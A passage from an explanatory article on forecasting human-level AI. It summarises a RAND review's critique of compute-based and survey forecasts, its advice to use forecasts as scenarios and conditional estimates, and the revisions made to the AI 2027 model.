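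How much a hardware slowdown matters depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, research will be automated before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. If agents stay poor at judgement for several more years, or a shortage of experiments holds them back, the slowdown will delay automation further.

### Forecasts as scenarios

The think tank RAND reviewed these methods in early 2026 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had language models draft most of the text, then checked and revised it. They report that prediction markets and compute-based models put human-level AI in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts had a median of 2047. They think some of the inputs have predictive value, because compute follows from the economics of hardware,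 investors are risking their own money, and the scaling laws have held up well.

Sarma and colleagues are more critical of the forecasts built on these inputs. Almost none of the forecasts has reached its predicted date, so nobody can say how well calibrated the forecasters are. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. Few outsiders have tested the influential models, and Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the main assumptions, publish how much each one changes the result, and compare predictions with events, as researchers do with climate models. There is a strong case for such tests because one choice about the shape of a curve can move a forecast date by five years.

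Until then, Sarma and colleagues recommend using the forecasts as scenarios. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for early and late AI in the same way. Governments could also decide in advance what would make them revise their plans, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or that automates more than half of AI research.

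The review also calls for conditional forecasts, which estimate how the date changes if investment or policy changes. Whitfill and colleagues' model produces this kind of forecast. Their website lets users enter any path for future compute and see the resulting time horizons, so an official could estimate how a limit on AI chips would affect them. The estimate would still depend on the assumption that compute limits research.

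Mistakes are also easier to find in an explicit model than in a vague feeling that AI is close. Anyone could discover that the curve in *AI 2027* became infinite after 45 months, and the AI Futures Project could calculate how many years each later correction moved the forecast. When the pace at Anthropic turned out to be very unlikely under the model, the group said so within a week and listed possible reasons, though it could not yet tell which was right. The corrections have not converged, however. One moved the forecast date later by five years, and the next three moved it earlier.
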